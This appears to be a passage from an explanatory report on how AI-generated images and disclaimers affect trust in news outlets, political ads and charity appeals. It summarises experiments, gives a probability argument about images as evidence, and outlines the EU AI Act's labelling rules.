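The paper also reports that AI images increased sign-ups by about 10 points among people who misidentified the picture. People who misidentified the AI image thought it was a photograph, while people who misidentified the photograph thought it was AI-generated, so only the first group trusted the picture. Among people with the same belief about the picture's origin, Adena and colleagues found no systematic difference between the AI image and the photograph. The 10-point increase therefore doesn't show that an unnoticed AI image works better than a photograph.

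The researchers randomly assigned the pictures but not people's beliefs about them, so the 10-point gap could exist even if the belief had no effect. Someone who already distrusts news websites may both refuse the newsletter and suspect the picture. The researchers also asked about the picture only after the sign-up decision, which makes it even harder to know whether the belief or the decision came first.

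To get around this, Adena and colleagues used the captions, which they had assigned at random. The AI label raised the share who thought the AI image was AI-generated from 45.8% to 51.6%, or 5.8 points. The agency credit lowered the share for the photograph from 47.2% to 42.9%, or 4.3 points. Together, the captions changed beliefs by:

5.8 + 4.3 = 10.1 percentage points

The researchers then found that opinions of the outlet changed along with the beliefs that the captions had produced, and the fall in perceived quality was statistically significant. The estimate for newsletter sign-ups was also negative, but too imprecise to be useful. The method assumes that captions affect readers only by changing their beliefs about the picture's origin. That may not be quite true, because an agency credit could also make a website look more professional.

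A believable picture's actual origin seems to matter little to readers, and probably less than where they think it came from. One participant who noticed the AI label wrote, "I assume the whole article, not just the photo, is AI generated." Editors who use AI images to save money may not expect readers to start doubting the writing as well.

The experiment used one article, one outlet and one pair of pictures. Readers might react more strongly to an outlet they pay for, or to a picture that is the main evidence for the story, such as an image of a particular police officer hitting a particular protester.

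### Disclaimers on political ads

Many US states require AI disclaimers on some political ads, but there is essentially no federal law on them, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026). New York University researchers tested such disclaimers by showing about a thousand people ads from fictional candidates. Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads* reports that viewers found the promoted candidate less trustworthy and less appealing when the ad had a disclaimer. In attack ads, the disclaimer hurt only the attacker. Brennen, one of the researchers, told Marketplace in *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024) that viewers' opinion of the candidate under attack did not change. Brennen added that viewers' opinions of the other party's candidates were already so low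 that the disclaimer could hardly lower them further.

The American Association of Political Consultants' foundation tested a disclaimer on an ad for a fictional mayoral candidate. It made one version without AI and another in which AI generated the candidate's voice and facial expressions, then showed each with and without the disclaimer. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* reports that approval fell sharply when the disclaimer appeared, even on the ad made without AI. Viewers trusted the ad less when the disclaimer was in larger type, and many didn't notice it in smaller type. Political consultants make these ads and have an interest in fewer rules, but the result resembles that of the university researchers. It also supports the complaint that if broad disclosure laws require the same words for a fake speech and a harmless background,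 viewers can't tell which one they are seeing.

### How a picture can harm its message

An AI picture can harm a message by drawing attention away from it. The main evidence is the East Anglia comments, most of which were about AI or the quality of the pictures. But someone who writes about a strange-looking hand may still have read the appeal. In the consultants' experiment, viewers gave the ad more attention after the disclaimer appeared, and looked at it more critically. This suggests that distraction may be less harmful than the suspicion that comes with it.

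The picture can also make the sender look careless or dishonest, and most of the experiments support this view. Baek and colleagues' participants found the advertisement less credible, which statistically accounted for the lower donations. Zhao and colleagues' participants thought the charity was less sincere, participants in the Jinan University studies suspected manipulation, and readers of the article from The Conversation thought less of an outlet that openly used an AI image. Explanations about cost also worked, which fits this view because an explanation can improve people's opinion of a charity without changing the picture.

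Finally, the picture may no longer serve as evidence. A Reddit user raised this objection to Charity Right, asking how anyone could believe that donations feed children "if you can't get an actual photo of a hungry child". The objection has some merit, because a photograph from Sudan shows that the charity or someone working for it went there, while anyone can generate a picture of the same scene from an office in Britain.

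Probability makes the argument more precise. Suppose a donor thinks there is an even chance that a flood has destroyed a certain village, and then sees a picture of the damage from a charity. The chance that the flood happened is now:

chance of the flood = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the chance that the charity would show such a picture if the flood had happened, and *b* is the chance that it would show one if the flood had not. A photograph is hard to get without a flood, so *b* is low. An AI picture is equally easy to make either way, so *b* is as high as *a*. With invented numbers:

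| What the donor thinks the picture is | *a* | *b* | Chance of the flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photograph | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% |
| An AI image | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% |
| Equally likely to be either | 0.9 | 0.5 | 64% |

An AI picture leaves the donor at 50%, where they started. It can show what a flood looks like, but it gives them no reason to think one happened. The last row shows that charities that use only photographs are affected too, because their pictures become much less convincing if donors can't tell them from AI images. Nearly half of Adena and colleagues' participants mistook an uncredited news photograph for an AI image. Axios reports a related worry about politics, that people can dismiss something real as another deepfake.

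Hardly any of the experiments test this explanation directly. Most measure whether people trust the sender or would give money, and few measure whether people believe that the event took place. Neither Baek and colleagues nor Adena and colleagues included a version with no picture, so their results can't show whether an AI image is worse than no image. In a better test, researchers would show people the same report with a photograph, a labelled AI image or no picture, and ask how likely the report is to be true. People should believe the report with the AI image about as much as the one with no picture if the image only fails as evidence, and less if it also makes the sender look dishonest.

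A picture can affect people's feelings even when they do not accept it as evidence. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor told Axios that voters who see a politician do something bad in an ad may keep their negative feelings even if they know the scene is synthetic. This could help explain why the disclaimer in the New York University experiment did not help the candidate under attack.

### What EU law requires

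Since 2 August 2026, the European Union has required organisations to label some AI-generated images. The rule, in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, covers deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-generated or altered images, sound or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a guide by the law firm Goodwin, explains that the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems but not this one. Breaking the labelling rule can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

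The definition is broader than it sounds. Under guidelines the European Commission (2026) published on 20 July, it covers people and events that aren't real, as long as they could plausibly exist, and it applies even if the organisation doesn't intend to deceive anyone. A realistic AI picture of a hungry child in a charity appeal would therefore probably need a label, even though no such child exists. An AI-generated picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower would not, because nobody would take it for a real scene.

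People must be able to see or hear the disclosure without special tools. Companies that make generators must also add marks that computers can read, but an organisation can't rely on those hidden marks to inform the public. Generators already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule.

The Act is more lenient with evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, where the use of AI can be disclosed in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The European Commission says the ordinary labelling rule applies if the work also informs the public. One of its examples of a work that doesn't qualify for the lenient rule is a realistic AI video of Holocaust scenes on social media, which people could easily mistake for historical evidence.

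In the survey of British charity workers, 94% were unaware of or unclear about their legal obligations on AI images. Bracegirdle's own summary in March 2026 said that the Act was already in force and required disclosure whenever an organisation used AI-generated images, but the labelling rule was still more than four months away and doesn't cover every AI image. The Commission's guidelines exclude an AI-generated cartoon of a historical event, for example, so a charity that follows Bond's advice and uses drawings may often have no legal duty to label them. A charity that uses a realistic AI image will usually need to label it, but can add a sentence explaining why it didn't use a photograph.
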